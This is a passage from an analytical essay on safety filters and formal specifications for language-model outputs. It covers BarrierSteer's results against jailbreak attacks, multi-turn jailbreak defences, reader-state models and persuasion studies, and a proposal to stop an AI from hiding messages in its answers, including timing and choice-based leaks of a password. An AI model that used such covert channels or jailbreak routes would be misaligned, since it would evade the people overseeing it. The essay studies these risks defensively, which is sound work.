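Tran and colleagues tested the method on four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. For most tests they used HarmBench, a benchmark of requests for harmful content, with 320 harmful behaviours for training and 80 others for evaluation. Nine attack methods rewrote the requests to get past the models' existing safety training. The researchers also used these nine methods to build the training data, so they added a tenth to the evaluation only, an adaptive attack that optimises against the defended model. The table gives percentages without and with BarrierSteer.

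| Model | Successful attacks, nine methods | Successful adaptive attacks | Harmless requests refused | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70.0 → 53.0 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74.0 → 19.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72.0 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62.0 → 24.8 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

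The method stops nearly all attacks of the kinds it was trained on. The adaptive attack still succeeds about half the time against Gemma, though results vary widely between runs. Tran and colleagues say that BarrierSteer preserves the models' usefulness. This is broadly true of three of them, but Qwen2 solved only about half as many maths problems as before. Strengthening the correction on Qwen2 by raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 1 cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 24.8% to 2.7%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless requests.

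They also trained 14 barriers on Qwen2, one for each risk category in a second dataset, WildGuardMix. The unprotected model gave harmful answers to 22.8% of the test prompts. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%. HarmBench's text classifier labeled the answers as harmful or not, so these percentages also describe the texts and not their effects on readers.

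The theorem behind the method is weaker than these results might suggest. It assumes that the hidden state moves smoothly and that the correction controls its movement over one step. Under those assumptions, a state in the permitted region stays there, and a state outside it moves back towards the boundary. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the condition only requires the violation to shrink by 1% per token, so halving it could take about 69 tokens. Tran and colleagues say that the guarantee depends on the learned barriers "accurately capturing the intended safety properties" and applies to hidden states, with no strict worst-case guarantee for the generated text.

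### Keeping a distance from the boundary

Even if the classifier is nearly right, a filter that only keeps its score non-negative leaves little room for error. In the token filter with $\gamma = 0.2$, a score of 0.6 can fall to 0.12, then 0.024, then 0.005 in three tokens without breaking the rule. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation via Barrier Lyapunov Control*, therefore require the score to stay above some positive number $\varepsilon$. Here $h$ is a fixed toxicity limit minus the text's toxicity score. One of the penalties they use is

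$$V(h) = \log \frac{h}{h - \varepsilon},$$

which grows without limit as $h$ approaches $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.4 at $h = 0.3$, 0.7 at $h = 0.2$, and 2.4 at $h = 0.11$. The filter chooses a target, such as $h = 0.3$, and makes the penalty fall towards its value at the target whenever it is higher. They prove that under suitable starting conditions $h$ never drops below its starting value or the target, whichever is lower.

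Singh and colleagues simulated the filter on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with only two tokens, each represented by a point on a circle. In 150 trials without disturbances, neither their filter nor an ordinary barrier filter let $h$ become negative. The median closest approach to the boundary was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with the ordinary one. The wider margin took about 56 times as much control effort. In two of the 150 trials (1.3%), $h$ still fell below $\varepsilon$, which the theorem seems to forbid. They think a plausible cause is that the theorem assumes continuous correction, whereas the simulation corrected at intervals. With an adversarial disturbance of 0.1 applied to the correction, $h$ became negative in 18% of trials, compared with 55% for the ordinary filter. They say their guarantees apply to the mathematical model and its toxicity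 score, and they make no claims about deployed language models.

Their work builds on Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, who model a language model's tokens as moving in continuous time. They prove that a controller acting on the first token alone can turn any function that meets mild assumptions into a barrier function. This is useful for control because the author can choose almost any classifier, but it also means the proof is no evidence that the classifier tracks harm. If an author shuffled the labels at random before training, the resulting score could still meet the assumptions, and the theorem would still hold.

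### The same text for two audiences

Better labels and more training data can make a classifier more accurate, but they cannot fix errors caused by leaving out the audience. Write $c$ for everything outside the text that affects its consequences, such as who receives it and what they already know. Suppose text $x$ is harmless in circumstances $c_1$ and harmful in $c_2$. A correct barrier would need $h(x) \ge 0$ in $c_1$ and $h(x) < 0$ in $c_2$. But $h(x)$ has the same value in both, so it must misclassify the text in one of them.

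Message B does little harm if the assistant sends it to the people on the protocol's list, who can already read the full version. On an open website, the same words may give a stranger the step they were missing. Suppose the list has grown to 98 people, and the assistant emails Message B to all of them and, by mistake, to two outsiders. A barrier on the text assigns the same value to all 100 emails, so any threshold either permits them all, including the two leaks, or blocks them all, including the 98 that do no harm.

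Message C might reach a private channel of five of the maintainer's colleagues, who argue about it and get on with their work, or it might reach thousands of people who are already sending him abuse. A classifier for personal attacks would give it the same score in both cases. If the wording is polite and every statement is true, the classifier might even rate the message as safe, although the second audience could still treat it as an instruction.

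A wider margin doesn't solve this. Singh and colleagues show that if two classifiers never differ by more than $\eta$, keeping a margin of $\varepsilon$ on one leaves a margin of at least $\varepsilon - \eta$ on the other. The same reasoning would protect readers if the classifier's score never differed from the actual harm by more than $\eta$. But if a text does no harm to one audience and the greatest possible harm to another, then on a scale from 0 to 1, any score based on the text alone is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A margin large enough to cover that error would block the text for both audiences.

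Text barriers are still useful for text that is harmful to almost any audience, or for a system whose audience hardly varies. They also cover some cases that labels miss, such as a dangerous protocol that a model assembled from public papers. A specification could combine the two, using a label check to decide who may receive the text and a barrier to catch harmful text with no restricted source.

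### Adding history and audience to the input

One reply is to replace $h(x)$ with $h(x, c)$, which the mathematics allows. In BarrierSteer the hidden state already reflects the user's request, so the prompt could include the recipient's name and role. Finding training labels that depend on these details is harder.

History is probably the easiest part of $c$ to add, because the system has a record of it. It matters because a user can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent. In an example from *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a model answers a single request safely but drifts into unsafe instructions when the same request is spread over four turns. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, address this problem by treating the whole dialogue as the system's state. They train a neural barrier function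 to predict when a user's next message would push the conversation into the unsafe region, and they filter out that message.

Such a barrier needs labelled conversations as well as labelled answers. *TRACE* (2026) compares the method with other defences. It reports that the training dialogues came from four kinds of multi-turn attack on GPT-3.5-turbo, and that the comparison used the barrier to protect a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. *SaFeR-Steer* built its conversations by expanding single requests into dialogues of up to ten turns. Annotators can read a conversation and decide whether it has become dangerous, but the conversation doesn't show what else the user has asked from other accounts.

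To account for audience, the training data would need to label the same text safe for one group and unsafe for another. If each text appears with only one audience, or has the same label for all of them, a classifier can fit the data well while ignoring the audience. The 14 barriers trained on WildGuardMix used 320 prompts each, or 4,480 in total. Judging an answer to each prompt for four audiences with five possible histories would take 89,600 labels. Each label would also be harder to assign, because an annotator who reads message C cannot see how angry its readers are or what happened to the maintainer last week, and would have to forecast the message's effect.

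Recorded outcomes could replace those forecasts. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, take this approach for AI agents that make purchases, drive cars or advise drivers. They define failure in terms of what happens in the world and not the agent's words. For a shopping assistant, failure might mean that the user's bank balance falls below their monthly living costs. If $\ell(s)$ is the distance from failure in world state $s$, the barrier is

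$$V(z) = \max_{\pi} \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(s_t),$$

where $z$ is the agent's internal picture of the situation and $\pi$ is a policy for acting from then on. $V$ is therefore the smallest margin the user will ever have if the agent does its best to avoid failure. If the user has \$2,500, needs \$2,000 to live on and has an unavoidable bill of \$400 tomorrow, $\ell$ is \$500 today but $V$ is only \$100. A \$200 purchase looks affordable today, yet it makes failure unavoidable unless more money comes in.

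Pandya and colleagues estimate $V$ by letting an agent practise in simulation, where it also learns how to recover when its planned action is unsafe. In all three simulated settings, their monitors were more reliable than monitors trained on text-based proxies for harm. Of the three, the driving adviser is closest to an informational action, because its words affect the car only through what the driver does in response. The simulation used to train it therefore has to include a driver who responds to advice.

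Nobody has a comparable simulator for the readers of message C, so its labels would have to come from real posts. Few posts are followed by serious harm, and that harm might have happened without them. If the filter blocks a post, nobody learns whether it would have led to harm. Publishing attacks on real maintainers to collect the missing labels would cause the harm that the specification is meant to prevent.

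The system may also not know $c$ when it needs a decision. It knows the address on an email, but a public post has no list of readers until people have read it. Pandya and colleagues note that when an agent's information fits several world states, a robust guarantee requires all of them to lie outside the failure set. For message C, this amounts to the worst-case rule from hazard analysis and produces the same false alarms.

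## Marking changes in the reader, and what to assume about how readers respond

To apply a worst-case rule to message C, an author needs a list of what readers might do after reading the post. The framework in *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) has a place for such a list. It treats a conversation as a two-party system and includes the reader's mind in the state.

### A joint state of world, AI and person

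The state of a conversation between one person and one AI system has three parts:

$$z = [\,s,\; z^{AI},\; z^{H}\,].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as which bowls are in the kitchen. The AI's internal picture of the situation is $z^{AI}$, which for a chatbot might be an encoding of the conversation so far. The last part, $z^{H}$, is the reader state, which for Bajcsy and Fisac means the person's current beliefs and intentions. In each round the AI takes an action $a^{AI}$, such as sending a sentence, and the person takes an action $a^{H}$, such as replying or switching on an oven. The three parts then change as follows:

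$$s_{t+1} = f^{s}(s_t, a^{AI}_t, a^{H}_t)$$
$$z^{H}_{t+1} = f^{H}(z^{H}_t, a^{AI}_t, a^{H}_t, o^{H}_t)$$
$$z^{AI}_{t+1} = f^{AI}(z^{AI}_t, a^{AI}_t, a^{H}_t, o^{AI}_t)$$

The terms $o^{H}$ and $o^{AI}$ stand for what the person and the AI observe of the world outside the conversation. The AI has direct access only to its own part of the state, but it can try to estimate the other two as the conversation goes on.

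In Bajcsy and Fisac's example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot tells the child to take a bowl. That sentence would pass any text classifier, but the child may pick a metal bowl and put it in the microwave, where it can spark and start a fire. Saying "a microwave-safe bowl" would have prevented this. The chatbot's sentence first changes $z^{H}$, because the child now intends to use a bowl, and the child's next action changes $s$. As with the car, the mistake comes some time before the damage.

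Bajcsy and Fisac define safety as the continued satisfaction of the person's critical needs. They distinguish these needs from values, which the AI should promote as far as it can but may trade off against each other. The failure set contains every combination of $s$ and $z^{H}$ in which a critical need goes unmet, for example because the person is injured, financially ruined, socially ostracised or psychologically harmed. A false belief is not a failure in itself, since a child can go on believing that any bowl will do and never come to harm.

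The AI can't see the whole state, so the guarantee covers only its inferred failure set, meaning the internal states in which it judges that a failure may have happened. This is a weakness because the AI can misjudge. A chatbot that is wrongly confident that the bowl is ceramic stays outside its inferred failure set even when the kitchen is on fire.

The AI also has to know what people need, and Bajcsy and Fisac suggest four sources for this: rules written by designers, explicit feedback from users (about an allergy, for instance), inference from a user's behaviour, and the common sense that language models pick up in training. For the last, they show that GPT-4 recognised a metal bowl in a microwave as a hazard, and that it found the danger in a conversation about making popcorn in which the assistant never asked what the bowl was made of. They call this evidence anecdotal.

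### The safe set and the filter

A state is safe if the AI has some way of continuing that avoids failure whatever the person does, within limits that the designers set. Write $\hat{A}^{H}(z^{AI})$ for the set of actions that the person might take, given what the AI knows. The set of safe states is

$$\Omega^* = \{\, z^{AI}_0 : \exists\, \pi^{AI} \;\; \forall\, \hat\pi^{H} \;\; \forall \tau \ge 0, \;\; z^{AI}_\tau \notin \mathcal{F}^{AI} \,\},$$

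where $\pi^{AI}$ is the AI's policy, $\hat\pi^{H}$ is any behaviour that stays within $\hat{A}^{H}$, and $\mathcal{F}^{AI}$ is the inferred failure set. The matching barrier function is the one that Pandya and colleagues train for shopping and driving agents, with a worst-case person added:

$$V(z^{AI}_0) = \max_{\pi^{AI}} \; \min_{\hat\pi^{H}} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; \ell(z^{AI}_t).$$

As before, $\ell$ is the distance from failure, and a state is safe when $V \ge 0$.

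A safety filter built on this definition has a monitor and a fallback policy designed only to avoid failure. Before the AI sends a message, the monitor checks whether the fallback could still avoid failure afterwards. If it couldn't, the filter replaces the message with one that passes the check. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if the starting state passes the check and the person's actions stay within $\hat{A}^{H}$, the AI never enters its inferred failure set.

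In the kitchen example, the chatbot's fallback might be to ask what the bowl is made of. If the child always answers before pressing start, the chatbot can safely say "take a bowl", because it can still ask in its next message. If the child may press start without reading further, the warning has to be in the first sentence. A sender in a conversation can therefore sometimes correct a mistake in time, since the next message goes to the same reader. The author of a public post can't rely on this, because the people who read the post may not see the correction.

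To compute $V$ step by step, Bajcsy and Fisac average over what the AI might observe next. If two observations are equally likely and lead to margins of 3 and −1, the average is 1 and the state counts as safe, although the person ends up in trouble half the time. To guarantee safety in every case, the calculation should use the lowest margin instead of the average.

When the paper appeared, engineers had built such filters only for machines like cars and aircraft. Bajcsy and Fisac expect the assurances from conversation filters to be statistical for the foreseeable future, because a neural network has to learn most of the parts.

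### When a reader may do anything

The size of $\hat{A}^{H}$ largely determines what the filter permits. Bajcsy and Fisac allow the set to range from every possible action to only the behaviour one would normally expect. The table applies three choices of the set to the kitchen example, assuming that the kitchen contains a metal bowl, the child knows what "microwave-safe" means, and the chatbot gets only one turn.

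| What the model lets the child do | "Take a bowl" | "Take a microwave-safe bowl" | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Anything that doesn't contradict an explicit instruction | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| The same, but the child never microwaves metal | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

In the middle row, saying nothing is less safe than giving careful advice, because a child without instructions may still use the metal bowl.

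The top row shows a general problem. Suppose that in every state where no failure has happened yet, the person has some action that would cause one. If the model allows every action, the worst-case person takes that action at the next step, whatever policy the AI follows. No starting state satisfies the definition, so $\Omega^*$ is empty. Even a chatbot that is switched off violates the specification, because the child can microwave a metal bowl without asking anyone. If the specification counts only failures that follow a message, it permits silence but no messages.

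Nondeterministic models of people, which give no probabilities, have this difficulty. They still work when a message gives its reader a new ability. Before message A is sent to a stranger by mistake, the stranger can't log in to the database however much they want to, and afterwards they can. The worst case is therefore different before and after sending, and a proof can use that difference.

Message C gives its readers no new ability, since they could already write to the maintainer, insult him or threaten him. It changes how many of them want to, and a list of possible actions doesn't capture that change. The worst case is the same with or without the message, so worst-case models of people are much better suited to secrets than to appeals to act.

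The obvious remedy is to leave some behaviour out of the list. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest excluding reckless behaviour, such as a harmful action by someone who knows its consequences. This is sensible in the kitchen, where the person at risk is also the one acting. With message C, however, it would exclude every reader who sets out to frighten the maintainer, and the specification most needs to cover those readers.

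### Probabilities and simulated readers

A probabilistic model can represent a change in what people want. Suppose 10,000 people read message C and each independently sends the maintainer a threat with probability $p$. The chance of at least one threat is $1 - (1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which is about 10% if $p$ is 1 in 100,000 and about 63% if $p$ is 1 in 10,000.

Telling these two values apart takes a great deal of data. If 10,000 people read an earlier post and none of them sent a threat, a standard 95% upper confidence bound for $p$ is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the new post would have a 95% chance of leading to at least one threat. The world model that Dalrymple and colleagues describe may return a set of probability distributions, so an author could use the whole range of plausible values. The guarantee would then have to hold for the highest value, which here is high enough to block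 the post.

The third option is to simulate readers with a language model. Bajcsy and Fisac propose prompting a model to produce varied replies to a message, including hostile ones. In support, they cite work from 2022 and 2023 in which models imitated human conversations, planned the behaviour of characters in a video game, and played the strategy game Diplomacy indistinguishably from people. These results concern typical behaviour, so a model could imitate an ordinary reader perfectly and still never simulate the reader who turns up at the maintainer's house.

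Rare responses would be easy to miss even with a perfect simulator. If 1 reader in 10,000 would send a threat, 1,000 simulated readers would include no threat about 90% of the time. Bajcsy and Fisac address this by training a virtual adversary to search for the most damaging response. That helps if the underlying model can represent the response, but searching the model can't show whether any responses are missing from it.

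*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) is closer to what a specification needs, because its experiments predict how people change. A recommender system chooses which items to show a user, and over time those choices affect what the user likes. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on records of what users saw and clicked. Given a user's history, the network estimates the user's current preferences. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they have it choose the next items, and then they simulate the user's click, add the click to the history and repeat.

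The forecasts were almost as accurate as forecasts made with full knowledge of how preferences change. But the users in the experiment were simulated too, and followed a rule taken from earlier research. The result therefore shows that the method can recover such a rule, but doesn't show that real people follow one. The method also needs records from many different recommenders, because the network has to predict reactions to sequences of items that nobody has seen yet. There are no records for the first post of a new kind, such as an attack written by an AI system that has read everything the maintainer ever published.

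Any model that predicts readers well can also help someone manipulate them. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge this risk and argue that a worst-case set is harder to exploit because it contains no information about which responses are likely. By the same argument, probabilistic and simulated readers are easier to exploit. An author who builds one to check outgoing messages should probably prevent the system that writes them from accessing it.

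### The dispute over modelling human psychology

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI hope that a sound over-approximation will make it unnecessary to predict people exactly. Nora Ammann gives a biological example in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that one could guarantee a virus can't infect people without simulating a human body, by checking every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and confirming that no pair would let the virus in. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which she accepts in exchange for soundness.

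The commenter who asked for a sound over-approximation of human psychology was asking for a test of this kind for messages. The virus test works because a virus has to get through the cell membrane. Nobody has identified a comparable step that every harmful message has to go through. One message may harm by informing its reader, another by making them angry, and a third by taking up time in which they would have called a doctor.

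Ammann claims less for the approach than some critics suggest. She doesn't consider it promising for building safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. She also thinks it less suitable for problems that depend on the actions of individuals, unless something like the law of large numbers evens those actions out. Message C illustrates this. If each of 10,000 readers independently writes a complaint with probability 1%, the maintainer will almost certainly receive between 70 and 130 complaints. If each sends a threat with probability 1 in 10,000, he might easily receive none, one or two. A model of the crowd can therefore predict the number of complaints fairly well, but not whether he receives a threat, which depends on individuals.

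Her critics see a tension in this position, because the post says the approach is meant for AI systems that may be able to model and exploit human psychology, and the psychology commenter expected it to fail on exactly that problem. The commenter also asked how much economically valuable work would be left if such systems were used only where formal proof is possible. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had attended the drafting workshop, called the claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible "risible" and the programme "vaporware". Another commenter thought "vaporware" was unfair because the original paper was less than a year old and several test projects had already been funded.

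Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, replied by moving the difficult judgement out of the software. In his example, a DNA synthesis machine makes only sequences on an approved list, which a biosafety board might draw up. A gatekeeper checks each request against the list, which requires no theory of biology. A company could similarly let its assistant send outsiders only messages from approved templates. That would suit an appointment reminder or a notice telling the contractor where to collect the password for message A. It wouldn't help a system that writes original posts, because nobody can approve a text before it exists.

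### Testing the one-bit proposal

Ammann separately proposes a way to prevent an AI from hiding messages in its answers. Each answer would come with a proof that it is correct and a proof that no other answer is. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit.

This works well for some questions. Suppose a user asks for the smaller prime factor of a 600-digit number that is the product of two 300-digit primes. The answer contains about 1,000 bits, but arithmetic determines all of them, so the AI can't use any to flatter or deceive the user.

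However, the limit restricts what the AI chooses, but not what the reader learns. "What is the database password?" also has exactly one correct answer, so a system that gives it to a stranger meets the uniqueness requirement and leaks the whole password. Message B has the same problem if someone asks for a temperature in the laboratory protocol and only one value works. The proposal needs a separate rule about who may ask which questions.

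Information passed through choices also accumulates, as it did when the agent leaked a password by choosing web pages. An AI could pass on one bit each time it answers or declines a question, and more by varying how long it waits before responding. A commenter on Ammann's post raised the timing problem and proposed a bound for human psychology on the same principle, under which people are safe from attacks of fewer than $N$ bits. The commenter admitted that nobody knows a good value of $N$. They added that it would have to depend on time, since a thousand hostile bits in a minute are more dangerous than a thousand over a year.

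I doubt that any useful value of $N$ is sound for every question. If a reader with a bleeding disorder asks whether to take aspirin, a wrong "yes" could kill them, even though it is only one bit. The proof of correctness protects this reader, and the verifier can't give that proof without a model of the reader's body.

Most writing has no unique correct answer. Ammann allows for this by suggesting a cap on the entropy of the AI's choice, meaning the number of bits the AI could convey by picking one acceptable answer over another. Suppose a system knows 20 true facts about the maintainer in message C and may publish any five. There are 15,504 possible selections, so the choice conveys at most about 14 bits. A cap of 14 bits would permit a post with the five facts that make him look most generous, and also one with the five that make him look most dishonest. To prevent the second post, the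 cap would have to be so low that the system could hardly choose its facts.

### How much a conversation changes people's minds

If an author can't bound what readers do, they might try to limit how much a message changes what readers think. Experiments can measure such changes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions. The participants then exchanged messages with a human or an AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

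| Persuader | Average shift compared with control, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups in the first two studies, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

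The AI could change behaviour too. In a separate study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of the change in attitude didn't last. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, and 2,782 rated their positions again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

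Suppose an author declares a reader state unsafe if a conversation has moved the reader's attitude by more than five points. On average, the AI's effect exceeds that limit at the end of the conversation but not ten months later, so the author also has to say when to measure. The immediate effect matters more for a vote next week, and the later one for a lasting change in someone's politics. The rule would also forbid the work of the debaters and the canvassers, which most people regard as legitimate.

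We can learn little from these averages about the most affected readers. An average of 13 points could mean that everyone moved by 13, or that one person in five moved by 65 and the rest didn't move. The participants were also paid to take part in a long exchange, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that those conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere. A stranger who scrolls past message C looks at it for a few seconds and gets no reply to their objections.

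The study does suggest one limit a system can follow without knowing anything about the reader, which is a cap on the length and speed of its replies. But the cap would do little for message C, because a single short post is already within it.

### Which changes count as unsafe

We could say that a message puts a reader in an unsafe state if it makes them more confident of something false. This test is more promising than one based on how much the reader's beliefs change, because a good teacher changes beliefs more than most propagandists do. Anyone who can check the system's claims can apply a version of this rule before the system sends the message, without measuring the reader.

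Readers can't be relied on to spot inaccurate claims. In the persuasion experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate ($r = 0.05$). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Labeling text as AI-written may not help either, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which such labels didn't reduce the persuasive effect. A truth rule would therefore catch inaccuracies that readers miss. But it permits any selection of true facts, including the five that make the maintainer look most dishonest.

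Carroll and colleagues avoid defining bad influence and instead list changes that they trust. Their main candidate is how a user's preferences would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. They then ask how much the user would have valued the items they chose if their preferences had developed in the trusted way:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\, x_t \cdot u^{\pi}_t - x_t \cdot u^{\text{safe}}_t \,\big].$$

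Here $x_t$ describes the item the user picks at time $t$, $u^{\pi}_t$ describes their preferences under the recommender $\pi$, and $u^{\text{safe}}_t$ describes the preferences they would have had otherwise. A large $D$ means the user enjoys what they get mainly because the system has changed their preferences.

For example, suppose a feed shows someone ten angry political posts. They value each at 0.9, but would have valued each at 0.5 after a random feed, so $D = 10 \times 0.4 = 4$. Suppose a different system gives a student ten statistics lessons. By the end, the student has come to enjoy statistics and values each lesson at 0.8, compared with 0.3 otherwise. If we use those values for all ten lessons, $D = 10 \times 0.5 = 5$, so the course counts as more suspicious than the feed. Carroll and colleagues accept that their approach will penalise some safe policies, because no list of trusted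 changes is complete. An author could add "learning statistics" to the list, but would then be making the judgement that the measure was meant to avoid.

In the simulation, a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement scored 35% worse on the measure than one that considered only the next click, which in turn scored 40% worse than one trained to keep $D$ small. The recommender trained to keep $D$ small still held users' attention. The measure seems best suited to problems like this, where a system gains by making people easier to please.

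There may be no general formula that works. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies decision problems in which the AI's actions can change a person's preferences, $\theta$. Each value of $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the AI's score depends on which preferences are used to calculate it. If the person's original preferences are used, the statistics student can never benefit from learning to enjoy the subject, but if the final preferences are used, the AI can score well by making the person want whatever is easiest to supply. The paper compares eight natural objectives and concludes that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical.

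Bajcsy and Fisac's failure set avoids part of this problem, because a belief change counts as a failure only if it leads to an unmet need. The statistics course is then safe, and so is the child's belief about bowls as long as the metal one stays in the cupboard. This seems to me the better starting point for a specification, since people agree more about injury and ruin than about good and bad persuasion. But whether a message is safe then depends on what the reader does next, so the specification's author again needs a bound on the reader's behaviour.

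### A bounded-reader rule for message C

Bajcsy and Fisac's state contains one person, who both talks to the AI and has the needs that it must respect. With message C, the readers talk and the maintainer has the needs. The state therefore has to include him as well as every reader:

$$z = [\,s,\; z^{AI},\; z^{1}, \dots, z^{n},\; z^{M}\,].$$

The failure set then concerns $s$ and the maintainer's state $z^{M}$. Suppose the author decides that more than 50 hostile messages in a day would violate his critical needs. He also assumes that at most a fraction $q$ of the $n$ readers will write to him, once each. The specification permits the post if $qn \le 50$.

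| Readers | Most messages if $q$ = 1% | Most messages if $q$ = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 (permitted) | 30 (permitted) |
| 4,000 | 40 (permitted) | 120 (forbidden) |
| 10,000 | 100 (forbidden) | 300 (forbidden) |

In a private channel of five colleagues, the total can't exceed five, so the post passes whatever $q$ is. The rule can treat the same text differently for different audiences, which a barrier on the text alone can't do. It doesn't need a model of anyone's psychology, only upper limits on a rate and on $n$. An author could estimate the limit on the rate from what happened after similar posts, but it could still be wrong, and readers who see each other's replies may write more than the earlier data suggest. For a public post, the limit on $n$ would have to come from the platform.

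The rule counts messages regardless of their content, but a single credible threat could harm the maintainer more than 50 insults would. If the assumed bound on readers' responses allows even one reader to make a threat, the specification forbids the post for every audience. A specification author who still wants to permit some criticism has to accept a small probability of a threat and state that probability.

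As in the kitchen example, a filter could change the wording instead of blocking the post. It might replace "tell him what you think of him" with "comment on the proposal, and don't contact him". Under a model in which readers follow explicit instructions, the new version passes. That assumption is reasonable for a child who has just asked for help, but much less so for thousands of angry strangers. The new wording would lower $q$ only to the extent that they complied.

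## Marking a message by its forecast contribution to harm

An author who accepts a small probability of a threat against the maintainer in message C must still decide how much of that probability the post adds. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines this quantity for an AI system that answers questions. The system forecasts the probability of a chosen harm with and without releasing an answer, and withholds the answer if releasing it would add too much to that probability.

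### The log-odds test

The forecasts come from a predictor $Q$, a model trained only to estimate how probable statements are. Its training data keep "somebody wrote that X" separate from "X is true", so that it learns to judge claims and not to repeat them. People choose a harm event $H$, which is either true or false, such as "the maintainer receives a credible threat within a month". If $c$ is what the system knows about the situation, the contribution of a release is

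$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \mathrm{do(release)}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \mathrm{do(withhold)}),$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds of a probability $p$. The system withholds the answer if $\Delta \ge \alpha$, a threshold that its designers set. Formally, the answer is itself a probability, such as a forecast that a user asked for. But Bengio and colleagues also intend the test for other actions, and one of their examples is a chatbot's replies.

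The "do" marks an intervention: the forecast changes whether the message goes out without changing the causes of the message. Suppose the maintainer receives threats in 10% of the weeks after an unpopular decision and in 1% of other weeks, whatever the system posts. If the system posts after every unpopular decision and only then, threats will appear in its records for 10% of the weeks with a post and 1% of the weeks without one. A predictor that relied on this correlation would attribute an increase of 2.4 in the log-odds of threats to the post, whereas comparing the same week with and without the post gives an increase of zero.

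An accurate answer can fail the test. Suppose a newspaper asks how likely the maintainer is to receive a threat this week. The chance is 10% if the system doesn't answer, but publishing a forecast of $q$ raises it to $0.1 + 0.5q$, because some readers take the forecast as encouragement. Bengio and colleagues require a released forecast to be correct once its own effects are included, so $q = 0.1 + 0.5q$, which gives 20%. Publishing this forecast would double the chance of a threat and add 0.81 to the log-odds.

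### Rare harms and common ones

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1. A message that raises the probability of $H$ from 1 to 2 in a million adds about 0.69 to the log-odds, so the system withholds it. A message that raises the probability from 10% to 10.5% adds about 0.054, so the system sends it, although the absolute increase is 5,000 times larger. A message can therefore multiply the odds by up to $e^{0.1} \approx 1.105$ without being withheld, and how much harm this allows depends on the starting odds.

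| Probability of $H$ if the system withholds | Limit with $\alpha = 0.1$ | Extra harms per million messages at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.105 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.105 in 1,000 | 105 |
| 10% | 10.9% | about 9,400 |
| 50% | 52.5% | about 25,000 |

This weighting is reasonable if $H$ is a catastrophe that almost never happens, because a single message that doubles its probability deserves attention. It suits message C less well, since threats against people in public disputes are fairly common. An author could add a second limit on the absolute increase, say 1 in 10,000, which would block the rise from 10% to 10.5%.

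Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so Bengio and colleagues clip the probabilities. They replace any value below some small $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon$ and cap values near 1 in the same way. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 100,000, a rise from 1 in a million to 2 in a million disappears, because both values become 1 in 100,000. A rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 50,000 counts as a doubling when it is really twentyfold. An author therefore has to set $\varepsilon$ below the smallest probability that matters.

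The threshold $\alpha$ also has to allow for forecasting errors. Suppose a draft actually adds 0.3, and the predictor's estimates have a standard error of 0.1. The chance that the estimate falls below 0.1 is about 2%. But if the writing system tries 100 equally harmful drafts with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is about 90%. This is another example of Goodhart's law. An author could reduce the problem by limiting the number of attempts.

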